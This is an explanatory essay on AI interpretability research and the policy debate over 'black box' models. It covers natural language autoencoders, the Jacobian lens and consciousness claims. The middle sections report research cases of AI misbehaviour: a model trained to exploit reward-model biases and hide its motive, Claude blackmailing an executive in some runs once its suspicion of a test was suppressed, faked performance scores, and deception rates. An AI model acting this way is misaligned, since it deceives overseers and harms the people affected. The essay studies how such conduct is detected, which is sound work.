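The problem affects the "microscope" as well as simpler tools like probes. Heap and colleagues (2025), whom the paper cites, trained sparse autoencoders on random networks and found features that looked interpretable. A persuasive label on a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the concept, because texts about bread, for example, have things in common whatever network processes them.

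According to the paper, a second problem is more fundamental because it remains even with perfect statistics. For example, a network might have one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. One researcher switches off B, sees that the output is still right, and reports that the network works through A. Another switches off A and reports that it works through B. Each explanation fits its researcher's experiment, and neither is simpler than the other. The researchers can test both explanations by forcing one part to 1 while X is 0. If they force A, the output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. Forcing B rules out the other explanation. They know which experiment to try in this example, but finding the right one is an unsolved problem in large models, where redundant routes may operate only in some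 contexts.

### How far the precedent applies

Interpretability researchers are in a much better position to find such errors than Bennett's generation of brain scientists. The study in Nautilus took over a year and more than $25,000 to scan about 50 people. Running a language model on another thousand prompts costs very little, and making a randomised copy of the model is hardly more difficult. Brain scientists have no healthy human brain with randomised connections to scan for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the field's position favourable because researchers can see the whole system, intervene anywhere in it and build such comparisons.

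Interpretability researchers can also address the problem of reverse inference. Poldrack complained that neuroscientists lacked the data to say how selectively a brain region responds. Researchers can collect those data for a feature in a language model by running the model on millions of texts and counting when the feature is active. They can then say in the announcement how often a "deception" feature is active in honest text.

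Repeating an experiment with the same prompts is of limited help because it removes anything like scanner noise but not the chance introduced by the choice of prompts. Suppose a researcher compares five deceptive prompts with five honest ones, looking for a feature that is active on all the deceptive prompts and none of the honest ones. If a model has 30 million features and each is active on a random 5% of prompts, about seven will match this pattern by chance. Repeating the same ten prompts will produce the same seven features, while testing ten new prompts would almost certainly eliminate them.

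Direct intervention is the strongest reason to doubt the comparison between brain scans and AI interpretability. fMRI researchers could only observe, whereas Lindsey and colleagues changed features inside Claude and predicted that it would answer "Sacramento". A probe's accuracy can be a false positive, like the brain activity that fMRI appeared to find in a dead salmon, but this result can't be, because a random network can't name any capital. The features could still be only one of several routes to the answer. That uncertainty matters when a company claims to have found *the* mechanism, but it matters less for the modest claim that something representing the state affects what Claude says.

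AI interpretability is harder for outsiders to check than brain imaging. Any laboratory with a scanner could repeat Bennett's fish experiment, and Vul and Eklund could criticise the field without anyone's permission. Only Anthropic can run the equivalent checks on Claude. A company that builds the model, develops the instrument for studying it and writes the press release can catch its own errors very quickly, but outsiders have to rely on it to look for them and publish what it finds.

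## Can researchers read a model's thoughts?

In 2026 Anthropic published two methods for turning a model's activations into words. In May it published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which generates a short description of an activation. In July it published the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to output. Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts demonstrations of both, wrote that NLAs let people "read a model's internal thoughts in plain English".

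That phrase could mean several things. If a method returns the word "baking" for the invented model that answers "oven", its developers might be claiming that:

- the activation contains information about baking
- the model uses that information when it chooses "oven"
- the model believes that the text is about baking, or plans to write about baking
- the method returns everything important, so if it doesn't return "robbery", the model isn't representing a robbery

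A model can contain information it doesn't use, as with the probe that distinguished good film reviews from bad ones in a network with random parameters. Williams and colleagues explain that philosophers reserve "representation" for a component whose function is to guide behaviour by carrying information about something. Steering can show whether a model uses information about baking, but showing that it has a belief or a plan takes more evidence, because a belief or plan should affect many kinds of behaviour in a way that makes sense. Researchers can't show that a readout is complete without an independent list of what the activation contains, which nobody has.

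### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA consists of two copies of the language model under study, each of which researchers train for a new job. The *verbaliser* takes in one activation, which the researchers insert into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a few short passages about it. The *reconstructor* receives only this description and has to produce the original activation. The training score is the squared difference between the activation h and the reconstruction ĥ:

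error = (h₁ − ĥ₁)² + (h₂ − ĥ₂)² + …

The verbaliser learns by trial and error to write descriptions that keep the reconstruction error small, and the reconstructor learns to use them better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that the trained NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. A reconstructor that always output the average activation would score 0%.

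Nobody checks during training whether a description is true, and Anthropic explains that researchers can't check this directly because they don't know what an activation encodes. A false description can therefore score well. The invented model's activation for "She put the dough in the" was (3, 5, 2). If the reconstructor turns the description "something about food" into (2, 3, 1), the error is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. If it turns "a French baker's sourdough recipe, with a place coming next" into (3, 5, 1), the error is only 1. The second description scores much better than the first, which is vague but true, even though the sentence mentions no French baker, sourdough or recipe.

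The descriptions don't have to be in English, since the two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The team now prevents this by first training both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which it asks to imagine what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". The verbaliser therefore starts by imitating Claude's guesses about what a model would think, and the team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases. To look for a hidden code, the researchers shuffled the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

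### Invented details

The descriptions often contain things that aren't in the text. When Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of the couplet about the carrot, the verbaliser's description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation, but the phrase isn't in that line. For a text about Korean historical records, the description included the name of a chronicle that isn't in the text.

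The researchers had another Claude model compare such claims with the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject. A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too unreliable to determine whether a particular claim was true.

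As the reconstructions improved during training, the verbaliser's descriptions became more informative, for example about a user's occupation. But the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout.

The team recommends reading descriptions for their themes and confirming anything important by another method. Anyone can catch an invented quotation by rereading the text, but rereading doesn't show whether a statement such as "the model suspects a test" is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside study, gives the example of an NLA describing a baking recipe as a text about dogs. It calls this description "implausible" but not false, because the model might have been representing dogs for some reason.

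Interventions give better evidence. The researchers edited the description of Claude's activation at the end of the carrot line, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

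This edit might only have made Claude more likely to say "mouse", because the word was in the new description. Another experiment avoids this problem. Researchers gave Claude instructions containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and used that change to steer Claude, it became much more likely to give an odd number, although the edit had added no number to the description. This is good evidence that Claude was using information about the reward, but the result is fragile because small changes to the prompt alter Claude's behaviour, and the set-up doesn't seem to work through the public version of the model.

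### Looking for a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help an auditor discover why a model misbehaves. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study described 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. For example, the model put chocolate in its recipes because, according to the study, reward models give such recipes higher scores. The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the single motive behind these odd habits.

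With an NLA but no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of its attempts, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The company calls the set-up a toy model of misalignment and interprets the result cautiously. An auditor that fails this often can suggest what to investigate, but it can't rule out misalignment. When the auditor could search only the texts from the first stage of training, which included the documents about the invented study, an ordinary text search worked well and the NLA added nothing. When it could also search data from later stages, it mostly searched that data and succeeded less often, but the NLA did help.

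Two details make the result weaker evidence of mind-reading. The researchers placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned some of the model's habits but not the motive, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to use. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its own parameters held some information about the false documents. It might have found the motive in the activations, or the activations might have prompted it to produce information stored in its own parameters. Only the first would count as reading the model's thoughts, though an auditor may not care about the difference.

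### What the Jacobian lens reads out

The verbaliser is a whole language model, and its developers can't tell which part of an activation led to which sentence. The Jacobian lens is much simpler. Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the model's vocabulary, researchers calculate how a tiny change in an activation would change the model's tendency to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. They average the answer over 1,000 prompts, to find what generally makes the model ready to say a word and not what happened to do so once. In calculus, a table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian:

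J = average of (change in the final activation ÷ change in this activation)

Combining J with the model's last step, which turns the final activation into word scores, gives a pattern for every word. To score a word, the lens multiplies the activation by the word's pattern, position by position, and adds up the results. If the invented model's pattern for "bread" is (1, 1, −1), the activation (3, 5, 2) gives it 3 + 5 − 2 = 6. If the pattern for "bank" is (1, −1, 1), it gets 3 − 5 + 2 = 0. "Bread" would then be high on the list, although the model is about to say "oven". (The real lens also rescales the numbers.)

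Anthropic uses the name J-space for what the model can represent by combining a small number of these patterns. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) pointed out that the J-space isn't a space in the usual mathematical sense. It also has no separate location in the model, since the patterns are spread over the same neurons as everything else. *A global workspace in language models* reports that the J-space holds a few dozen concepts at any moment and accounts for under 10% of the model's internal activity.

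The best-known experiment used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it partway through the model's layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern and left the rest of the activation unchanged, Claude answered "6". If the "spider" pattern had only reflected a decision made elsewhere in the model, the answer should have stayed "8".

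The researchers also suppressed the J-space by removing its most active patterns at every point in the text. Claude could still write fluently, answer multiple-choice questions, find facts in a passage and tell positive text from negative. But its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to nearly zero, and it became worse at summaries and rhyming poems than a much smaller model. The hardest tasks may simply be the easiest to break, so this result alone could mislead, as similar evidence misled Jonas and Kording when they disabled the transistors of their chip.

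A narrower experiment is more convincing. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. General damage to the model wouldn't produce these particular mistakes. Claude apparently holds information about the language in more than one form, and uses the form in the J-space to answer questions.

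### What happened when others tried it

Anthropic sent drafts to several outside experts and published their responses. The responses, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, include a partial replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and two junior researchers. The three built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public parameters, from only 25 short prompts. *J-Space*, an explainer on the website Hugging Face, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

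Nanda's group got mixed results. Using the lens, they found relevant words across languages and recovered the intended word behind a typing error. Swapping patterns only weakly changed the model's reports of what it had in mind. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks could be because his group made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

The questions most like the spider one could be answered in two steps. For example, a model could name the capital of the country where champagne comes from by first getting to France and then to Paris. Replacing the intermediate word did change Qwen's answer, but it was puzzling that replacing the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suggests that the patterns for "France" and "Paris" may overlap because both contain something like "Frenchness". Swapping "France" for another country would then push the model directly towards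 that country's capital, without a second step of reasoning.

The same explanation could also account for one of Anthropic's more striking demonstrations, in which a single swap of "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, since all of those answers are associated with China or Asia. But Anthropic also found that, in Claude's middle layers, replacing the intermediate word worked better than replacing the answer, which overlap doesn't explain. Arithmetic is even harder to explain this way. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive groups of layers. Nanda was persuaded that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the lens gives an approximate view of it.

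### Does the model believe what the readout says?

Both methods can detect concepts, and the interventions show that Claude uses some of them. Calling a concept a belief is a stronger claim, which Anthropic made when it wrote that Claude suspects it is being tested more often than it lets on. NLA descriptions showed signs of this suspicion in 16% of runs of a test of destructive coding, on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

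The researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each of Claude's responses and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and in both, people were discussing how to design tests. The idea of a test was certainly present, but Claude didn't necessarily believe it was being tested. Likewise, a description of a problem as having a benchmark's format may only show that Claude recognises the format.

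As well as counting words, the team rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic, which tended to reduce the signs of suspicion, and steered Claude towards the idea of being tested, which increased them. Both results would be expected if Claude believed it was being tested, but also if it only recognised the format of a test. The team says that its percentages are useful for comparing conditions and don't measure how strongly Claude believes anything.

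The Jacobian lens provides evidence about how a model's internal patterns affect its behavior. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it both a reason and an opportunity to blackmail an executive, but it never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, Claude blackmailed the executive in some runs. So the patterns seem to affect Claude's behavior roughly as a suspicion would. Nanda is more cautious, because suppressing the pattern for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word. Claude may behave differently because it can't write "this looks fake" in its reasoning. He still expects some real effect, since Claude without the suppression didn't blackmail anyone even when it hadn't written down a suspicion.

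A list of words also leaves out who is doing what to whom. The lens showed "blackmail" and "leverage" while Claude read about the executive's affair. Claude might have been considering blackmail or might have noticed that somebody had set up a story about it. In another case, the lens showed "manipulation" while Claude typed false values to fake a performance score. The word could reflect an intention or just describe the text accurately. Anthropic's interpretation is often sensible, but the researchers have to infer how each word relates to what Claude is doing.

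The evidence that researchers can read a model's plans is stronger than the evidence that they can read its beliefs, at least for rhymes. Anthropic's researchers have used circuit tracing, NLAs and the Jacobian lens to find the rhyme word inside a model before it writes the line that ends with that word. With each method, they also changed the line by changing the word.

### What the readouts miss

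The evidence suggests that the readouts are incomplete. In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Researchers found suspicion in fewer responses with the NLA than by simply reading Claude's text. This was partly because they sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it. An NLA can therefore also miss suspicion that Claude doesn't write down.

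The team also finds it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens, because an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Researchers can therefore only sample from long sessions, in which an AI agent may have the most opportunity to do harm.

The Jacobian lens needs less computation, but it can return only single tokens from the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes some Chinese phrases, and Nanda's group found that the lens returned one meaning "what does this mean", along with similar phrases, for puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry whose genre wasn't yet clear. When the researchers steered Qwen away from these phrases, it recognised fewer puns. Nanda suspects that models with a mostly English vocabulary represent the same idea but have no single token for the lens to return. Anthropic says that the lens captures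 the model's workspace only "approximately and incompletely".

Researchers can compare the two methods, and agreement between them is some evidence that a reading is correct. But Nanda points out that both depend on how the model represents words, so they may share errors. He expects the lens to produce many false positives, and would use it mainly to suggest explanations that other experiments can test. NLAs have worked well for this. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began, which led the team to suspect the training data. The team confirmed this when they found prompts there that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

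### What the J-space results say about consciousness

Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reported that the research paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times. Much of this usage comes from global workspace theory, which inspired the experiments. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared channel that the other systems can use.

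Philosophers distinguish two things that people call consciousness. *Access consciousness* means that a system can report a piece of information, reason with it and use it to guide action. *Phenomenal consciousness* means that being in a certain state feels like something. Anthropic claims that the J-space supports many functions of access consciousness. It says that its experiments don't show that Claude has experiences, and that perhaps no experiment could. It also says that the brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate, while Claude's develops in a single pass through the layers and contains almost entirely words.

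In their commentary for Anthropic, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, find strong evidence that Claude has *some* representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single stream, as human consciousness seems to. The lens selects patterns by their effect on future words, so it is unsurprising that the patterns it finds have wide effects, and different patterns might have them for unrelated reasons. They remain highly uncertain whether language models have experiences, but think the results should modestly raise people's estimates of the probability that they do.

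Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it enter the workspace. By that definition, the J-space is evidence of at least some degree of consciousness. They still urge caution, because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. A reader who rejects their definition can accept all the experimental results without concluding anything about whether Claude has experiences.

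### Is "thought" the right word?

The argument over such words is older than language models. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a program's author hopes it does. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND may start to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understands.

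Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London made a related case about language models in 2022. He argued that when a model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", it produces the words most likely to come next. To *know* the fact in the ordinary sense, it would have to be able to check what it says against the world. He accepted that mental words can be useful shorthand, as when people say a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, but warned that people can more easily take the shorthand literally when the machine talks. Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender renewed McDermott's complaint in 2026 and want writers to name what a system does instead of using words that imply a mind.

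Defenders reply that mental words can describe the role something plays, regardless of what it is made of. Computer scientists have used "memory" this way for decades, and few people think that a laptop recalls past experiences. Dehaene and Naccache defend stronger words in the same way. If information plays the same role in Claude as conscious information plays in people, they see no reason to refuse it the same name just because Claude runs on silicon. Butlin and his colleagues add that the J-space results count against the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper that Bender co-wrote.

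Mental words can also help researchers predict what a model will do. Anthropic reasoned that if Claude thinks with things it might say, changing what it would say on reflection should change how it behaves. The company trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on what to say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. On uninterrupted tasks, the rate of fabricated answers fell from 0.25 to 0.07 and the rate of deception from 0.38 to 0.05, according to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*. When the researchers suppressed words like "honest" in the J-space, most of the improvement disappeared. Nanda liked the experiment but thinks other theories of how models work could have suggested it too.

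McDermott's test is a good way to sort these cases. If the "spider" and "ant" patterns were called G0034 and G0035, swapping them would still change the answer from 8 to 6, but nobody could have predicted the 6. The label "ant" makes that prediction possible. The word "thought" adds less, since "Claude's representation of a spider" would have led to the same prediction. Other labels depend on a generous reading. When researchers tell Claude not to think about something and it fails, the lens often shows "damn", which Anthropic describes as if Claude were recognising its own lapse. It could be, but "damn" also often follows a failure in the text models learn from.

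More serious words, such as "lying" and "deception", need more care. Williams and colleagues ask whether language models have the mental states that lying requires, which on the usual account include believing that what one says is false. In one of Anthropic's audits, a user asked Claude to solve a sum with a calculating tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491, the right answer, and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the answer itself, so the team concluded that Claude had registered a mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported the simpler explanation that Claude had worked out the sum before it used the tool.

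## Is AI a black box, and what have lawmakers been told about opening it?

The term "black box" comes from engineering, where it means a device known only by its inputs and outputs. Engineers are often content with that, and can test a radio, for example, without opening it. In politics, people usually use the term to complain, but about quite different things.

### Secret, unfamiliar or too complex

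Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three kinds of opacity in a 2016 paper on machine learning. A system's owner may keep it secret, the person looking at it may lack the training to understand it, or the system may be so complex that even experts with full access can't say why it produces a given output. Burrell attributed the third kind to a mismatch between machine learning, which handles huge numbers of variables at once, and the way people reason.

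The remedies differ too. A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, and someone without training can hire an expert. Neither helps when the experts are baffled as well. A system can also be open in one sense and closed in another:

| System | Does the owner keep it secret? | Can a layperson follow it? | Can an expert explain its outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender's unpublished points formula | Yes | Probably, once it is public | Yes, once it is public |
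| An open-source web browser | No | No | Yes, with enough time |
| Gemma 2 | Its parameters are public | No | Only in part |
| Claude | Yes | No | Only in part, even at Anthropic |

Politicians and witnesses easily shift from one meaning of "black box" to another. At a July 2023 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Amy Klobuchar asked why researchers need data from social media companies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered that his group had negotiated with a large platform for three years before it backed out. His complaint was about secrecy. Amodei then said that transparency matters "even as a broader issue" and mentioned his company's research on what happens inside AI systems, which is about complexity. Klobuchar had run out of time, and the chair, Richard Blumenthal, promised to return to "the black box algorithms".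 A law that made platforms share their data could have helped Russell, but it would not have solved Amodei's problem, since Anthropic already has all the data on its own models.

Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution did something similar in a statement for a Senate forum that November. In Brookings' *Making AI more explainable to protect the public*, she first says that experts struggle to understand why a model behaves as it does, and soon afterwards defines black boxes as internal workings that "are invisible to users". But the workings of almost all software are invisible to its users, even when its programmers understand it completely.

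### The claim that nobody understands AI

Amodei wrote in his April 2025 essay that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers don't understand their own AI systems. He thought the alarm was justified because this ignorance is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

Many experts agree that researchers don't understand what happens inside modern AI systems. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, answers "No." It quotes Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who in 2024 called it "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". The page contrasts language models with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, because Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant. Russell told the senators that for most of the past 80 years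 researchers built AI systems whose workings they understood, but that with language models the principles of operation "remain a mystery".

Amodei's claim that this lack of understanding is "unprecedented" is harder to defend. People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. Amodei mentions in a footnote that people understand many systems, including economies, in principle but not in detail. The claim is more plausible for machines alone, since people who assemble a machine from parts usually know what the parts are for.

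Researchers do know something about how AI works, though "nobody understands" can also suggest that they know nothing. If Anyone Builds It describes a 2024 demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab. Many language models at the time wrongly answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce had collected the sentences that most strongly activated each position in a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another AI to summarise them in English. When the small model got the question wrong, some of the most active positions were associated with the September 11 attacks, with dates and with Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed these activations, the model gave the right answer.

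Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the site's two authors, applauded at the end of the demonstration. He also reflected that fixing such a mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial. On the site, he and his co-author give two estimates that are best read as expressions of pessimism. They guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be for the big problems in AI. Elsewhere they write that researchers have reached less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, and admit that they didn't calculate this figure.

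People who accept that nobody understands these systems want very different policies. The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, quoted in Fox News' *Elon Musk’s call to pause AI developments ‘exactly correct’*, warned against a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Russell wanted licensing, outside testing and recalls until developers can prove that their systems are safe. Amodei wanted to keep building while interpretability catches up. Someone could also want no new rules at all, as most people would have with aspirin when nobody knew how it worked.

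The disagreement is about how much harm a poorly understood model might do before anyone notices. Amodei concedes that developers who can't see inside a model can neither rule out that it will deceive people nor find strong evidence that it will. He writes that some people find the theoretical arguments for such dangers compelling and others find them "laughably unconvincing", and that he sympathises with both.

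### The claim that the problem is solved

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told President Biden that the black-box problem no longer existed, and it later repeated this to the British Parliament. One of its partners, Martin Casado, made the same claim to the United States Senate in a statement for a forum on AI risk held on 6 December. He wrote that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*). Neither his statement nor the version sent to Biden and Parliament identifies any of these advances, although Casado begins his by complaining that people who predict catastrophe offer little or no data.

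The sentence about black boxes comes in the middle of an argument against restricting open-source AI:

1. Anyone can read open-source code.
2. Thousands or even millions of people therefore search it for flaws.
3. They find and fix the flaws faster than a company working in secret would.
4. Open-source AI is therefore safe enough to make "overbearing regulations unnecessary".

This argument is reasonable for ordinary software, although a serious flaw called Heartbleed went unreported for two years in a widely used open-source security program. It doesn't apply to language models, because a million people could look at a model's parameters without spotting a flaw. Step 2 of Casado's argument therefore fails unless the black-box problem has been solved.

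A weaker argument for openness doesn't depend on that claim. Outsiders can experiment on a model whose parameters are public, as Nanda's group did when it tried Anthropic's Jacobian lens on Qwen. They can't do this with Claude. Casado could truthfully have told the senators that open models help researchers work on the black-box problem, but he would have had to admit that the problem still exists. He would also have had to address the risk that people can remove an open model's safeguards, which Yoshua Bengio had pointed out at the July hearing.

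Interpretability researchers objected strongly. If Anyone Builds It quotes Nanda as saying that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Casado later acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to Biden along with Yann LeCun, Tyler Cowen and others, said he hadn't proofread it. He called the statement "clearly incorrect" but added that he didn't "care much about that issue". As far as the website's authors know, neither the firm nor any signatory has corrected the record with either government.

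The state of the research at the time supports Nanda. In October 2023, Anthropic showed that a sparse autoencoder could find interpretable features in a tiny one-layer language model. Nobody knew whether the method would work on a large model, and Anthropic didn't publish features from Claude 3 Sonnet until May 2024. In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah was still writing about "The Next Five Hurdles".

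In *EIS XIII*, an interpretability researcher who posts as scasper (2024) criticised how Anthropic presented its autoencoder work and wrote that this seemed to have led to at least one such claim in a policy memo. Cody Rushing, a reader, thought the criticism was unfair because Anthropic had said clearly that the problem was far from solved. Another commenter blamed only the firm and accused it of lying to governments. Someone replying in the same thread mostly agreed, but suggested that researchers could write more defensively, since a sentence like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" is easy to misuse. That seems reasonable, though careful wording would not stop someone who is willing to cite no source. Nobody has shown that the firm got the idea from Anthropic.

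A more defensible claim of success came from Mike Capps, who told another Senate forum that transparent AI "is available today". WRAL TechWire's *AI safety is imperative* (2023) explains that he meant a different kind of AI, which his company, Howso, sells, and wasn't claiming that anyone had opened up ChatGPT. Cynthia Rudin, the Duke computer scientist who had doubted the early "AI neuroscience", agreed with him about the harm black-box models do. For decisions such as parole, a simple model that people can read may work about as well as a complicated one, and when it does, there is little reason to use a black box. But nobody has a readable model that can hold a conversation as Claude does.

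### Who gains from each claim?

Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and rules for open models could reduce the value of some of those investments. The firm led an investment in Mistral, a French company that had published the parameters of its first model, in the same month as Casado's statement. The following August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener that his AI safety bill would "hinder innovation and investment".

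Casado, in turn, accused large companies of wanting licensing because it would shut out smaller competitors. That suspicion isn't unreasonable. At the July hearing, Amodei had asked for new models to pass rigorous safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders, which Anthropic could afford more easily than a start-up.

An AI company could both lose and gain business by announcing that nobody understands its product. Amodei writes that opacity keeps AI out of some financial work, and that it is "literally a legal blocker" for mortgage decisions, which have to be explainable by law. His warning is a little more credible because it could lose Anthropic sales. But he also writes in the same essay that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage" in industries that value explanations, and that it is investing in interpretability start-ups. Anthropic could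 therefore benefit if the warning persuades customers that opacity is dangerous and that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors in dealing with it.

Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that interpretability had no commercial value for roughly the first four years Anthropic worked on it, and that the company published its work so that others could benefit. This is evidence that money wasn't the original motive. But he was answering an interviewer who had asked whether the company's mission was just marketing, so he had a reason to make this point.

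The pessimists also have interests. Yudkowsky and his co-author are selling a book, and they campaign against building superintelligent AI, a position that is easier to justify if interpretability is hopelessly behind. But their website says that they are fans of the field and that they once urged a foundation to spend a billion dollars on it.

A speaker's interests are a reason to check a claim, and of these two claims, the one that the problem was solved holds up less well. Casado and Carmack both signed the statement that it was solved, and both later conceded that it wasn't. Their concessions are better evidence that the problem remained unsolved than anything Amodei says about his own company's field.

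### What Amodei wanted governments to do

Amodei thought it was too early for a law requiring an "MRI for AI", so he preferred making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He called this a "race to the top", in which companies could learn from one another and the public could see which of them were behaving more responsibly.

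Asking for disclosure is sensible when nobody knows what the standard should be, but developers can comply without revealing much. A developer could truthfully report that it had examined a model with interpretability tools and found nothing alarming, which is uninformative unless readers know what the tools would have missed. The rule would be more useful if it required companies to report how often the same tools had found deliberately planted faults.

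Anthropic had already suggested a disclosure law in its response to a California task force. In September 2025 California enacted one, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Anthropic supported the bill, but it is difficult to say how much its suggestion mattered because, as Amodei acknowledges, the task force's report contained some of the same ideas.

He also requested export controls on advanced chips. He argued that if democracies led China by a year or two, they might be able to "spend" some of that lead on getting interpretability to work before building the most powerful systems. If both sides reached that point at the same time, neither would dare to slow down.

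The plan depends on the leading companies being willing to slow down once they have the lead. In a footnote, Amodei says he is "quite skeptical" that they would, even within democratic countries, because the economic value of AI is so great. He compares slowing down to stopping a freight train with your toe. He thinks truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown barely possible, and interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence. So the pause meant to give interpretability time to mature may not happen until interpretability has matured enough to justify it. A lead could still help if researchers made good use of the time without anyone slowing down, but then it isn't clear what part of their lead the companies would be giving up.

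Like Casado with open source, Amodei supported export controls before he made the argument about black boxes. He writes that he had "long been a proponent" of them, mainly for national security reasons, and presents the extra time for interpretability as an additional benefit. The controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. This doesn't refute his argument, but people who don't already favour the controls may want to ask whether the interpretability argument is enough to convince them.

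### How a comparison can get into policy

Lawyers have studied AI metaphors for longer than AI companies have been writing essays about them. *AI is Like…*, by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, reviews 55 comparisons for AI and describes how a metaphor can influence what engineers build, who studies the consequences, what reaches the political agenda, which remedies seem feasible, and how judges apply the law.

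Maas's best-known example is "cyberspace". The American military treated the internet as another domain of conflict, like land or sea, and Maas writes that this expanded the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. Metaphors for data have similar effects. Describing data as oil implies that it belongs to whoever extracts it and leads governments to worry about having enough, while describing it as sunlight implies that everyone should share it.

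Metaphors for the inner workings of AI models have already come up in court. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their pictures. Critics compared the programs instead to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting but keeps no copy. The comparison could help decide whether training a model infringes copyright. Interpretability research could help a judge here, because how much of a particular picture a model has stored is partly a question of fact.

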